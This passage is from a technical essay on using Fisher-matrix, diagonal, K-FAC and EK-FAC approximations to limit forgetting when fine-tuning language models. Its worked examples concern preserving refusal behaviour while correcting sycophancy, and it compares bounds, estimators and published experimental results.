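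For safety, underestimating the damage is much worse than overestimating it. Wiest's objection that the empirical Fisher barely protects behaviour the model performs almost perfectly applies here too, even though the Fisher entry is exact. A constraint with ε = 0.03 would allow refusals to fall from 99.9% to 50%, although a correction for sycophancy may not push them that far.

### A theorem and its test

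Xiao and colleagues prove a preservation theorem for CurvDelta by adding up the bound for each layer given in the previous section. In the notation used here, it is

D(Δ) ≈ ½ΔᵀGΔ ≤ ½ Σₗ κₗ‖ΔWₗ‖².

G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals F for KL divergence. Under the theorem's assumptions, the update satisfies the KL limit if Σₗ κₗ‖ΔWₗ‖² ≤ 2ε. The sum is over the weight matrices that training adapts, ‖ΔWₗ‖² is the sum of the squared changes to matrix l, and κₗ is the highest curvature left in that matrix after projection.

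Those assumptions are strong. The outputs must vary smoothly with the weights, which is reasonable for most language models. The quadratic approximation must hold for the whole update. The weight matrices must not interact, and the curvature of each must have the form that K-FAC assumes, a product of two small matrices. The "≤" is proven given the K-FAC assumption, but the "≈" can err in either direction, so the theorem doesn't limit the true KL.

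Xiao and colleagues tested the bound by making Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget a tenth of a set of invented authors, using a version of their method that trains low-rank adapters. They measured the KL on the material the model was supposed to retain, using three learning rates and three values of γ, a threshold that removes more high-curvature directions as it rises. The table gives the lowest and highest setting of each.

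| Learning rate | γ | Measured KL | K-FAC estimate of ½ΔᵀGΔ | Computed bound | Measured KL ÷ bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.013 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,050,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.039 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 23,000 |
| 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.041 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 345,000 |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.074 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,400 |

The largest of these bounds, 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, implies that output probabilities changed by at most 0.4 percentage points on average. The measured KL was 0.074, which allows an average change of up to 19 points, so the bound did not reliably limit the damage. The projection still helped, since the best projected adapter ended with a measured KL of 0.013, compared with 0.043 for an ordinary adapter.

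Raising γ at a fixed learning rate lowered all three quantities, and raising the learning rate at a fixed γ increased them. But when both settings change, the bound and the measured KL can rank runs differently. The run with learning rate 0.0001 and γ = 0.5 had slightly less measured KL than the run with 0.0005 and 0.9, yet its bound was about 15 times higher. So the bound helps in choosing γ at a given learning rate, but it is a poor guide to which of two arbitrary corrections did less damage.

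Curvature was correlated with forgetting in other experiments. *MixSD* (2026) uses a diagonal empirical Fisher to calculate the ratio of the curvature along each update to the average curvature over all directions. Across about 40 checkpoints per model size, this ratio's correlation with forgetting was 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 for the length of the update alone. A Fisher matrix can evidently help identify risky updates even if it does not give the right scale for the damage.

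### What could explain a gap of a million?

Xiao and colleagues note that the local quadratic model works on a smaller numerical scale than the KL measured after full training, but this mostly describes the gap without explaining it. The explanations below are conjecture, though the published numbers are evidence that some of them are incomplete.

One possible explanation for the gap between the measured KL and the K-FAC estimate is a scaling error in the K-FAC factors. If a program averages the loss over 1,000 tokens before computing gradients, each gradient is 1,000 times too small and its square is a million times too small. However, the paper's formula adds the losses, so this error would occur only if the code differed from the formula. A constant scaling error would also make the measured KL a fixed multiple of the estimate, but the multiple varied from about 0.8 million to 25 million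 over the nine runs.

The updates may also have been too large for the quadratic formula, since training made ten passes through the data. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* that low curvature guarantees nothing beyond the radius where a quadratic fits the loss well. But the mismatch shrank at higher learning rates. With γ = 0.5, the measured KL was 6.7 million times the K-FAC estimate at the lowest learning rate and 0.8 million times at the highest. Large updates could produce this pattern only if the KL rose very steeply at first and then levelled off.

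Interactions between layers can't account for much of the gap. If a Fisher matrix has L blocks, leaving out the interactions between them understates ΔᵀFΔ by at most a factor of L. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so L is 196.

Errors within each block seem more promising to me as a matter of arithmetic, because nothing comparable limits their size.

The projection keeps the directions where K-FAC estimates the lowest curvature, and these are likely to include many whose curvature it underestimates. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw something similar when noise in supposedly harmless directions lowered their network's score.

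An experiment that takes little compute would help separate these explanations. The researchers could shrink a finished update to a tenth and then a hundredth of its length and measure the KL each time. If the estimate became accurate, the error came from the size of the update. If the estimate stayed inaccurate, the estimated matrix must be wrong.

### Rare damage and long answers

Suppose the developer measures the average KL directly instead of relying on the estimate, and finds that it is 0.02. The average can be this low even if a few prompts changed a lot. For example, 99% of prompts might not have changed at all while 1% had a KL of 2. If the original model refused a request 99.9% of the time, a KL of 2 is enough to cut refusals to about 13%.

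Li and colleagues prove that no formula can turn the average KL into a limit on the worst case. They consider a model whose behavior changes in only one context, where the KL is 1. As that context becomes rarer, the average approaches zero while the maximum stays at 1. The average does limit how common severe damage can be. If it is 0.02, at most 1% of prompts can have a KL of 2 or more. This limit helps little if dangerous requests make up less than 1% of the preservation set, or if users deliberately search for prompts on which the model fails.

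The guarantee also weakens as answers get longer, because the KL between two models' complete answers is the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over the text the original model would have written up to that point. At 0.02 per token, a 200-token answer has a KL of 4. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit of √(4/2) ≈ 1.41, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 1. For the inequality to guarantee that the probability of any outcome for the complete answer changes by at most 10 points, the KL would have to average no more than 0.0001 per token.

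The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, where researchers use divergence limits to bound the error in predicting how an update will change the average reward. Li and colleagues give an example with 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. The classical bound on the error is 1,677, although the reward only ranges from 0 to 1. Their own tightest bound is 4.1, which is still too loose to be informative.

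*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shifts at early tokens contribute more to the error bound because they affect more of the text that follows. The first token of an answer can determine whether the model refuses. If the model's probability of starting a refusal falls from 0.999 to 0.5 and the later token distributions don't change, the KL is 0.685 at the first token but only 0.0034 when averaged over 200 tokens.

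### A limit that developers could use

The simplest improvement is to use the quadratic approximation to propose an update, then measure the true KL before accepting it. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a reinforcement learning method, uses the approximation to choose a direction and a maximum step length, then searches along that direction for a step that keeps the true KL within the limit and improves the objective. Without the search, the method occasionally took steps so large that performance collapsed.

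In the refusal example, suppose the limit is 0.024. The formula would accept the full step, which lowers refusals to 50%. The measured KL is 0.685, so the developer halves the step. The KL is now 0.027, still slightly too high. Halving the step again brings the KL to 0.003, which is within the limit, and the model still refuses 99.4% of the time.

Comparing the measured change with the predicted one also shows whether the formula is still usable. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) describes an optimiser that makes this comparison for its training objective and restricts its steps more tightly when the prediction is poor. A developer correcting a language model could likewise compare measured and predicted KL, and recompute the Fisher matrix when they diverge. This check would have revealed the mismatch in the CurvDelta test.

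The average change measured on a sample of prompts may differ from the true average. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) handles this with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies only to quantities with a known range. It therefore can't be used for KL, which has no upper limit, but it can be used for the size of a change in probability, which always lies between 0 and 1. With 1,000 independently drawn prompts, we can be 95% confident that the true average change is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured average. The prompts must not have been used in training or model selection, because the change measured on those prompts may be misleadingly small.

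Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also offer a guarantee that applies before training. They compute a range for each weight so that any update that stays within these ranges keeps accuracy on a test sample above a chosen level, whatever data or optimiser produced it. However, the bounds loosen in deeper and wider networks, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. In their CIFAR-10 image experiment, they updated only the final layer after the first task. Their language experiments used classifiers, which are much easier to certify than models that write long answers.

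For a model that writes text, developers can set separate limits for the behaviours that matter most and test complete answers. If a corrected model refuses all of 1,000 new dangerous requests, drawn independently from the kind it will face, developers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of such requests. Even a very small average KL over ordinary prompts can't support that conclusion.

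## How is the diagonal Fisher computed, and how far can it be trusted?

A developer can get an unbiased estimate of a language model's diagonal Fisher with about as much compute as one training pass over the preservation set. Many programs compute a different quantity under that name, and the difference is largest for the behaviour to which the model assigns the highest probability. Even an exact diagonal ignores interactions between weights, which in a large model can cause a much bigger error than a poor estimate does.

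### Ways of estimating it

Each diagonal entry Fᵢᵢ is the average of the squared rate of change sᵢ² over texts in the preservation set and possible next tokens. Methods for computing it differ mainly in how they handle the possible next tokens.

The exact method computes sᵢ for every token in the vocabulary, squares it, and weights the square by the token's probability. This requires one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) per vocabulary entry at every position in the text. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 20 million passes, which would take 23 days at a tenth of a second each.

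A method that takes less compute draws one token at each position from the model's own probabilities and squares only the rate at which that token's log-probability changes with each weight. The resulting estimate is correct on average. Soen and Sun (2024) show in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of draws and differs between weights.

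This noise matters most for confident behaviour. In the earlier example of a model that refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.999, nearly all of the Fisher entry of 0.000999 comes from the one draw in a thousand in which the model complies. After 1,000 draws, there is a 37% chance that the model has never complied, in which case the estimate is 0.000001, a thousand times too small.

*Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (Sun, 2025) uses a method that avoids most of this noise. The program multiplies each possible token's log-probability by a random sign and by the square root of its probability (held fixed), adds up the results, and squares the gradient of the total. Squaring also produces products of different tokens' rates, but these average to zero because the signs are random. In the refusal example, a single draw of signs always gives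 an estimate between 0.00094 and 0.00106. Combining many texts in one pass adds noise, but Sun proves that the estimate's standard deviation stays within a fixed multiple of the true value.

The empirical Fisher, which uses the data's own tokens, costs the same as sampling, but the result is generally biased.

The last recipe adds up the gradients of a batch and squares the total. It is popular because PyTorch, which most researchers use, normally returns only a batch's combined gradient. According to van de Ven, two widely used continual-learning libraries compute the Fisher this way with the data's own labels, so this is probably the most common version in the field.

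| Recipe | What it estimates | Backward passes for a 200-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum over outputs | The Fisher diagonal, with no sampling noise | 20 million |
| Tokens sampled from the model | The Fisher diagonal, with noise | 200, or 1 if summed before squaring |
| Random signs | The Fisher diagonal, with less noise for confident answers | 1 |
| The data's own tokens | The average squared training gradient | 200 |
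| The data's own tokens, summed before squaring | The square of a combined training gradient | 1 |

The exact sum is the only option that is infeasible with a large vocabulary. Summing the gradients across positions before squaring doesn't change the estimate on average if the tokens are sampled from the model. The square then includes products of gradients from different positions, but these average to zero because each gradient averages to zero under the model's own probabilities. The products may not average to zero if the tokens come from the data.

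Summing can also change the scale. If a program averages the loss over a batch of 128 examples, and the examples' gradients are independent and average to zero, the squared batch gradient is about 128 times smaller than the average squared gradient. This would explain much of why van de Ven's batched version needed such a large λ.

The bias is also simple to remove for language models. If the original model writes the answers in the preservation set by sampling from its unmodified probabilities, the data's tokens are samples from the model and the two recipes are the same. This doesn't work if the model always picks its most likely token, because the set then lacks the rare alternatives that supply most of the Fisher entry for a confident answer.

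### What is wrong with the data's own labels?

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) warns that the empirical Fisher is considerably less useful than the true Fisher as a measure of curvature. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) develops this criticism in detail and points out that, despite its name, the empirical Fisher isn't a sample-based estimate of the Fisher, because its labels come from the data and not from the model.

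Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher agrees with the true Fisher only when the model's probabilities match the process that generated the data and there is enough data for the model's capacity. The usual defence of the empirical Fisher assumes that a good fit to the data is enough, but a large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly without meeting these conditions. The empirical Fisher then nearly vanishes, as Wiest pointed out, although the loss will generally still have curvature.

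In the refusal example, if the data contains 999 refusals for every compliance, the same ratio the model produces, the average squared rate is 0.999 × 0.001² + 0.001 × 0.999² = 0.000999, which is the correct Fisher entry. If the data contains only refusals, the average is 0.000001, about a thousandth of the correct value.

The empirical Fisher can be a poor approximation even when the model is accurate. In a set of small classification problems, Kunstner and colleagues found that it worked well for a model with 73% accuracy whose assumptions were correct, and badly for models with at least 85% accuracy whose assumptions were wrong. On one regression problem, training steps computed with the empirical Fisher pointed in almost the opposite direction to those computed with the Fisher itself. That result doesn't carry over directly to EWC. An optimiser divides by the matrix, so entries that are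 too small make its steps too large, whereas in EWC they leave weights unprotected.

They recommend the true Fisher in almost all cases, since sampling one label from the model takes no more computation than using the label in the data. Continual-learning researchers have been slow to follow this advice. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the data's labels and calls the result the diagonal Fisher, and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines the Fisher matrix itself with the data's labels.

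### How much does the recipe matter in practice?

Van de Ven compared the recipes by using EWC to train networks on a sequence of image tasks. The harder test, Split CIFAR-10, divides ten image classes into five tasks of two classes each. He tried a wide range of λ for every recipe and averaged each result over 30 runs. The table gives the final accuracy at the best λ, with its standard error.

| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
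|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples per task | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| Labels sampled from the model | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| The data's own labels | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| The data's own labels, batches of 128 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

Every version of the penalty prevented most of the forgetting. The best version scored 1.6 points higher than the worst, which scored almost 14 points higher than no penalty. If the runs are independent, the gap between the exact Fisher and the version that uses the data's own labels is only about 1.6 standard errors, though Van de Ven calls the advantage of the exact calculation substantial. On the easier Split MNIST, all versions reached about 99%, compared with 85.41% for no penalty.

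Based on these results, he recommends computing the Fisher exactly on fewer examples when computing power is limited. This is good advice for two classes, where 500 images need only 1,000 backward passes. With a vocabulary of 100,000, 1,000 passes are only a hundredth of what a single token position needs. For a language model, the practical way to estimate the exact Fisher is to use sampled tokens or random signs.

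These tests also used the best λ for each recipe, which hides scale errors that would affect a developer who can't tune λ as thoroughly. Average accuracy can't show whether a recipe gave the least protection to the most confident answers.

### Does importance vanish when the model is confident?

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, argue that EWC has a basic flaw because it underestimates the importance of weights when the model is confident. They analyze the last layer of a classifier, which computes a score (logit) for each class that softmax turns into a probability. In their formula, the importance of the weights for the correct class is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of that class. As p approaches 1, the importance approaches zero, and EWC lets later training change the weights.

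Their remedy, logits reversal, changes the sign of every logit while the program computes importance, but leaves the model itself unchanged. The class to which the model gave the highest probability now gets the lowest, so the loss on the correct label and its gradient are both large. The table shows how this changes the multiplier in the one-weight example with two possible answers.

| Probability of the correct answer | Exact Fisher, p(1 − p) | Data's own label, (1 − p)² | Reversed logits, p² |
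|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 | 0.998 |

Liu and Chang attribute the vanishing to the Fisher matrix, but their formula uses the data's labels, so part of it is an estimation error. At p = 0.999, a correct estimate would be a thousand times higher. The rest is real, because a confident answer is insensitive to small changes in the logits. The exact value becomes a problem only when EWC applies it to large changes. For the earlier fall in refusals from 99.9% to 50%, the exact value is 29 times too low, the data-label version is 29,000 times too low, and the reversed-logit version is 35 times too high.

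The values computed with logits reversal therefore don't measure the curvature of KL divergence. In this example the true curvature never exceeds 0.25 at any probability, so 0.998 can't measure it even for large changes. A developer could still use the result as an importance score and tune λ, but a limit such as ΔᵀFΔ ≤ 2ε would no longer indicate how much the outputs change.

The remedy also shifts protection towards answers that are confident and match the label. It gives little to answers that the model considers unlikely, even if small changes would affect them. The reversed probabilities add up to 1, so when there are many outputs and the correct one's share is close to zero, the others share nearly all of the total. If three logits are 10, 0 and −10, the third output has a reversed probability of more than 0.9999, and its weights get almost as much protection as those of the correct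 output. Liu and Chang criticise a rival method for protecting outputs with very negative logits, but their remedy can do the same. In a language model, such outputs would be tokens that make no sense in context.

The reported gains are nevertheless large. Liu and Chang trained image classifiers on groups of new classes without storing old examples, and each classifier had to choose among all the classes seen so far. On CIFAR-100, starting with 50 classes and adding five groups of ten, final accuracy rose from 14.61% with plain EWC to 50.23%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with ten later groups, it rose from 5.76% to 58.94%. The gains were smaller when the classes came in 20 equal groups. On CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy rose from 5.48% to 18.00%.

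They also trained a model that handles images and text on four tasks in sequence. The second task asks whether a statement about two photographs is true. Both versions of the model scored about 73% on it when it was first learned. After the last task, accuracy on it was 52.13% with plain EWC and 66.51% with reversed logits.

Some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better choice of weights. Liu and Chang list importance scores for five classes, computed on images from one of them, and plain EWC already ranked the correct class highest. Logit reversal raised that class's share of the total from 56% to 62%, while its score rose about 190-fold, from 0.219 to 41.38. The paper shows how accuracy varies with λ for the new method but not for plain EWC. On the image-and-text tasks, both versions learned the last task almost equally well (59.30% and 59.38%), so plain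 EWC may have had room for a larger λ. A fair test would tune λ separately for the exact Fisher, the data-label version and reversed logits.

### Can a developer reuse the optimiser's records?

The Adam optimiser already keeps a running average of each weight's squared batch gradient to set step sizes. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) tested whether this average could replace the diagonal of the empirical Fisher.

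In the EWC experiment on Split CIFAR-100, which has ten tasks of ten classes each, accuracy was 75.96% with the Fisher, 75.30% with Adam's record and 61.82% with the baseline. Computing the Fisher took about 21 minutes, while loading and rescaling Adam's record took less than a second. Without rescaling, Adam's record reached only 61.53% with the λ chosen for the Fisher, no better than the baseline.

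It is unclear how much of the 14-point gain over the baseline comes from the Fisher weighting. The paper first describes the baseline as training with no penalty, then as training with a uniform penalty, which treats all weights equally. If the baseline had no penalty, the comparison shows that EWC helps, but not that it matters which weights EWC protects. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' early MNIST test, which included a uniform penalty, is clearer evidence that the weighting matters.

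Adam's record was also less reliable in one of the harder tests, which used shuffled MNIST images and required the network to identify which task each image came from. Accuracy was 48.25% with the Fisher, 46.73% with the baseline and 29.64% with Adam's record.

For corrections, the bigger drawback is that the developer can't choose the preservation set. With the usual setting, Adam's record mostly reflects the last thousand or so training steps. If those steps taught the model to agree with mistaken users, the penalty would help preserve that habit. Developers also rarely publish the optimiser's records with a model's weights.

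### What the diagonal leaves out

The earlier example of two weights whose effects cancel showed that the diagonal can penalise a harmless change. It can also underestimate a harmful one. Suppose two weights each have a Fisher entry of 1 and strongly affect the same outputs, so that

F = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

Raising both weights by 1 gives an estimated KL of ½(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 1.9, while raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1 gives ½(1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.1. The diagonal approximation leaves out the off-diagonal entry of 0.9, so its estimate is 1.0 for both changes.

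Changing λ can't correct this, because the diagonal Fisher gives the two changes equal penalties when the true penalties differ by a factor of 19. A larger λ protects more against the first change but makes the second, nearly harmless one even harder to make, and correcting sycophancy may require changes of the second kind.

The error can be far larger with more weights. An off-diagonal entry Fᵢⱼ can be as large as √(FᵢᵢFⱼⱼ), so the only upper limit that the diagonal guarantees for n weights is

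ΔᵀFΔ ≤ n Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ Δᵢ².

The two sides are equal when all the weights affect the outputs in the same way and contribute equally to the change. For a model with eight billion weights, the guaranteed limit is therefore eight billion times the diagonal estimate. A developer who wanted to guarantee a KL of at most 0.02 would have to keep the diagonal estimate below 0.00000015 even for one rank-16 adapter with 131,072 entries.

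Real weights won't all be perfectly correlated, but many weak correlations can still have a large combined effect. Suppose 100,000 weights each have a Fisher entry of 1 and every pair has an off-diagonal entry of 0.01. If all the weights rise by the same amount, the full Fisher penalty is about 1,000 times the diagonal estimate. If each weight instead rises or falls at random, the interactions mostly cancel and the diagonal estimate is about right. Fine-tuning on a few hundred similar examples moves weights in a coordinated way, so the diagonal may be least accurate for the kind of update a correction makes. The error depends on whether that update lines up with the directions that affect the behaviour being preserved.

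### Rotating the weights or adding a direction

One remedy is to take the diagonal in different coordinates. In the two-weight example, one new coordinate could measure how far the weights move together and the other how far they move apart. In these coordinates, F has 1.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the diagonal approximation is exact.

A full rotation of this kind would need a matrix as large as F itself. EK-FAC, a variant of K-FAC, instead uses two small rotations for each layer. *ONG* (2025) explains that EK-FAC takes the diagonal in the coordinates given by the layer's two Kronecker factors, where a diagonal captures most of the curvature. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the rotations and the diagonal need about 50 million numbers, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for the full Fisher block. The accuracy of the approximation depends on how well the Kronecker factors describe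 the layer.

Another remedy keeps the original coordinates and adds a low-rank term, which penalizes movement along a few chosen directions. In the two-weight example, a diagonal entry of 0.1 for each weight plus 0.9 times the square of (Δ₁ + Δ₂) gives exactly ΔᵀFΔ. Each added direction takes as much memory as one diagonal.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, use a single direction and no diagonal. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Wang and colleagues found that at the noisier steps, the gradients of different training examples are nearly parallel. If they all point along the average gradient μ, the empirical Fisher is close to a multiple of μμᵀ, and the penalty reduces to

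(λ/2) c (μᵀΔ)²,

where c sets the scale. This costs about as much as a diagonal penalty.

They checked the approximation on a diffusion model small enough to compute the full matrix. The relative error of the diagonal was close to 1.0 at every noise level, about as bad as replacing the matrix with zeros. The single direction was more accurate at middle and high noise levels. The error measure sums the squares of all entries, so many small interactions can together outweigh the diagonal, as in the example with 100,000 weights.

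In their continual-learning tests, a model learned to generate new classes of images one group at a time. They combined each penalty with a form of replay that trains the new model to match the old one on images the old one generated. The table gives average scores after the last group, using a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images (lower is better).

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 20 groups |
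|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Replay and diagonal penalty | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Replay and rank-1 penalty | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Diagonal penalty only | 128.6 | 86.1 |
| Rank-1 penalty only | 120.0 | 74.3 |

Adding the diagonal penalty to replay made the images worse on all four datasets, while adding the rank-1 penalty improved them. Without replay, neither penalty worked well. The experiments used λ = 15,000 throughout, so the diagonal penalty might have done better with a value chosen for it. Approximations with two to five directions, estimated by a different method, did no better than the single average gradient.

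This shortcut may not work for language models. In the diffusion model, one direction accounted for about 99% of the empirical Fisher's total curvature at the noisier steps, but in another kind of image generator it accounted for only about 50%. The method also depends on the data's own labels. With tokens sampled from a language model, the average gradient is zero by construction, so it can't supply the direction to protect. A developer would have to find the main directions another way, and the extra directions would help only if they included those along which the correction moves. Keeping more of the matrix doesn't always help, either. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* found no benefit from replacing the diagonal with the fuller empirical Fisher in one variant of its projection method.

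## How much accuracy does a Kronecker-factored approximation recover?

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the interactions between weights in the same matrix, which the diagonal approximation ignores, but it leaves out interactions between layers. It usually needs two to four times as much memory as the diagonal approximation, and in direct comparisons it has usually prevented more forgetting. It is better for identifying risky changes than for predicting how much damage they will do.

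### Deriving K-FAC for one layer

James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced K-FAC in 2015 to speed up training. It exploits the structure of linear layers, which hold most of a language model's weights. A linear layer multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix W to produce an output y = Wa, so the weight Wᵢⱼ carries input aⱼ to output yᵢ. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the log-probability of a token changes with yᵢ. By the chain rule, the rate for the weight is

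sᵢⱼ = gᵢaⱼ.

The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore the outer product gaᵀ. A feed-forward matrix in Llama-3.1-8B with 4,096 outputs and 14,336 inputs has 59 million weights, but the 18,432 entries of g and a determine its entire gradient.

The layer's block of the Fisher matrix holds the average product of rates for every pair of weights:

F(ij, kl) = average of gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ.

K-FAC assumes that the input products aⱼaₗ are statistically independent of the gradient products gᵢgₖ. The average of the whole product is then the product of two averages:

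F(ij, kl) ≈ Sᵢₖ × Aⱼₗ,

where Sᵢₖ is the average of gᵢgₖ and Aⱼₗ is the average of aⱼaₗ. The block is the Kronecker product of A and S, a large matrix that contains every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. A program stores only the two small matrices. The table gives the storage for the 4,096 by 14,336 layer, including EK-FAC, a corrected version described below.

| Approximation | Numbers to store | Memory at 4 bytes each |
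|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 59 million | 0.23 GB |
| K-FAC | 222 million | 0.89 GB |
| EK-FAC | 281 million | 1.1 GB |
| Full block | 3.4 quadrillion | 13.8 million GB |

The program can also compute the penalty without building the full block. For a change ΔW, it computes SΔWA, multiplies each entry by the matching entry of ΔW, and adds up the results. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Chen and Garner, 2024) reports that this takes on the order of mn(m + n) operations for an m by n matrix, compared with mn for the diagonal. For the layer above, each evaluation takes about as much arithmetic as training the layer on 6,000 tokens.

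In the earlier example of two weights with an interaction of 0.9, K-FAC gives the correct estimate whether the weights move together or apart, provided that both feed the same output and the interaction comes from correlated inputs. If the weights belong to different layers, K-FAC sets their interaction to zero, as the diagonal approximation does.

This omission can cause errors in attention layers. A transformer computes attention scores by multiplying queries by keys, which come from separate weight matrices. Doubling every query weight and halving every key weight leaves the scores unchanged, but K-FAC penalises both changes as if each did harm. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats K-FAC as undefined for attention and applies it only to feed-forward layers. That seems too strict, since each attention projection is a linear layer, and Chen and Garner used K-FAC on query and value matrices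 with good results.

### Where the independence assumption fails

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Hessians Matter* that K-FAC loses the link between inputs and gradients on individual examples because it assumes the two are independent. Suppose a weight's input is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and the gradient at its output is 1 or −1 on those same tokens and 0 elsewhere. The true Fisher entry is 0.01, which the exact diagonal would give. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input by the average squared gradient and gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is 100 times too small.

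Rare behaviour is likely to have this structure. If a weight's input is active only on dangerous requests and its output matters only for those requests, K-FAC understates the weight's importance by a factor of 1,000 when they supply one in a thousand tokens of the preservation set. A larger preservation set with the same mix of texts wouldn't reduce this error.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) can repair this kind of error. It works in three steps:

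1. It finds the eigenvectors of A and S. Each pair, with one eigenvector from A and one from S, defines a direction in which the layer's weights can move.
2. It passes over the data again and measures each gradient along these directions.
3. It uses the average squared gradient along each direction as the curvature, where K-FAC would use the product of two eigenvalues.

With one weight there is only one direction, so EK-FAC gives the correct value of 0.01. With more weights, EK-FAC still uses K-FAC's directions, which can be wrong.

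For example, suppose a layer has one output and two inputs, which equal (2, 1) on half the tokens and (2, −1) on the other half. The rest of the network uses the output only in the first case, where the gradient is 1 or −1. Changing the weights by (1, −2) does no harm, because the output for the input (2, 1) changes by 2 − 2 = 0. Changing them by (1, 2) shifts that output by 4. The true values of ΔᵀFΔ are 0 and 8, but K-FAC and EK-FAC both give 4 for each change. They can't distinguish the harmless change from the harmful one because they don't record which inputs occurred when the output mattered. Sycophancy and proper updating on evidence could be hard to separate for the same reason, if the model uses the same neurons differently in the two situations.

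Transformers add another source of error because a layer processes every token in a text, and attention lets its output at one token affect predictions at later ones. The gradient for one prediction is therefore a sum of outer products from many tokens, and squaring it produces cross terms between different tokens. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) derives the Kronecker form for transformers by dropping these cross terms and replacing each token's curvature with an average. The approximation should therefore be less accurate when tokens affect one another's loss, as they do in a language model.

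### Comparisons with the diagonal

Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, first tested K-FAC against forgetting by training a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on a sequence of 50 tasks, each a version of MNIST with shuffled pixels. With K-FAC, the network's average accuracy after all 50 tasks was over 90%, almost as high as that of a network trained on all the data together. The paper plots the result for the diagonal approximation but doesn't give the number in the text. At every penalty strength shown, the network was less accurate with the diagonal approximation than with K-FAC on the first task, on the latest task and on average.

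They also trained a convolutional network on five image datasets in sequence. Average final accuracy was 85.40% with K-FAC and 82.71% with the diagonal. They repeated the test with a separate penalty for each earlier dataset, as in the original EWC. The two versions finished within 0.2 points of each other on the first three datasets, but K-FAC did much better on the last two, reaching 85.75% against 79.80% on house numbers and 58.78% against 53.29% on CIFAR-10. In this test, the diagonal protected the old tasks well enough but also blocked changes that the new tasks needed. When correcting sycophancy, the equivalent failure would be a model that keeps its other abilities but also stays largely sycophantic.

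McInerney, Kong and colleagues (2021) applied K-FAC to a transformer in *Kronecker Factorization for Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting in Large-scale Medical Entity Linking*. The task was to match a medical term in a text to the right entry in a standard list. They initialised a 46-million-parameter model from the first three layers of BERT and trained it on different sequences of three datasets. On average, K-FAC reduced forgetting by 51% and the diagonal approximation reduced it by 27%. The table gives accuracy on the first dataset after the model had also learned a second.

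| First dataset → second | Before the second | No penalty | Diagonal | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMentions → 3DNotes | 84.8 | 63.8 | 76.4 | 80.6 |
| MedMentions → MedNorm | 84.8 | 60.5 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| 3DNotes → MedMentions | 80.2 | 55.4 | 61.3 | 71.8 |
| 3DNotes → MedNorm | 80.2 | 35.9 | 49.0 | 75.0 |
| MedNorm → MedMentions | 91.0 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 25.4 |
| MedNorm → 3DNotes | 91.0 | 19.0 | 29.3 | 24.9 |

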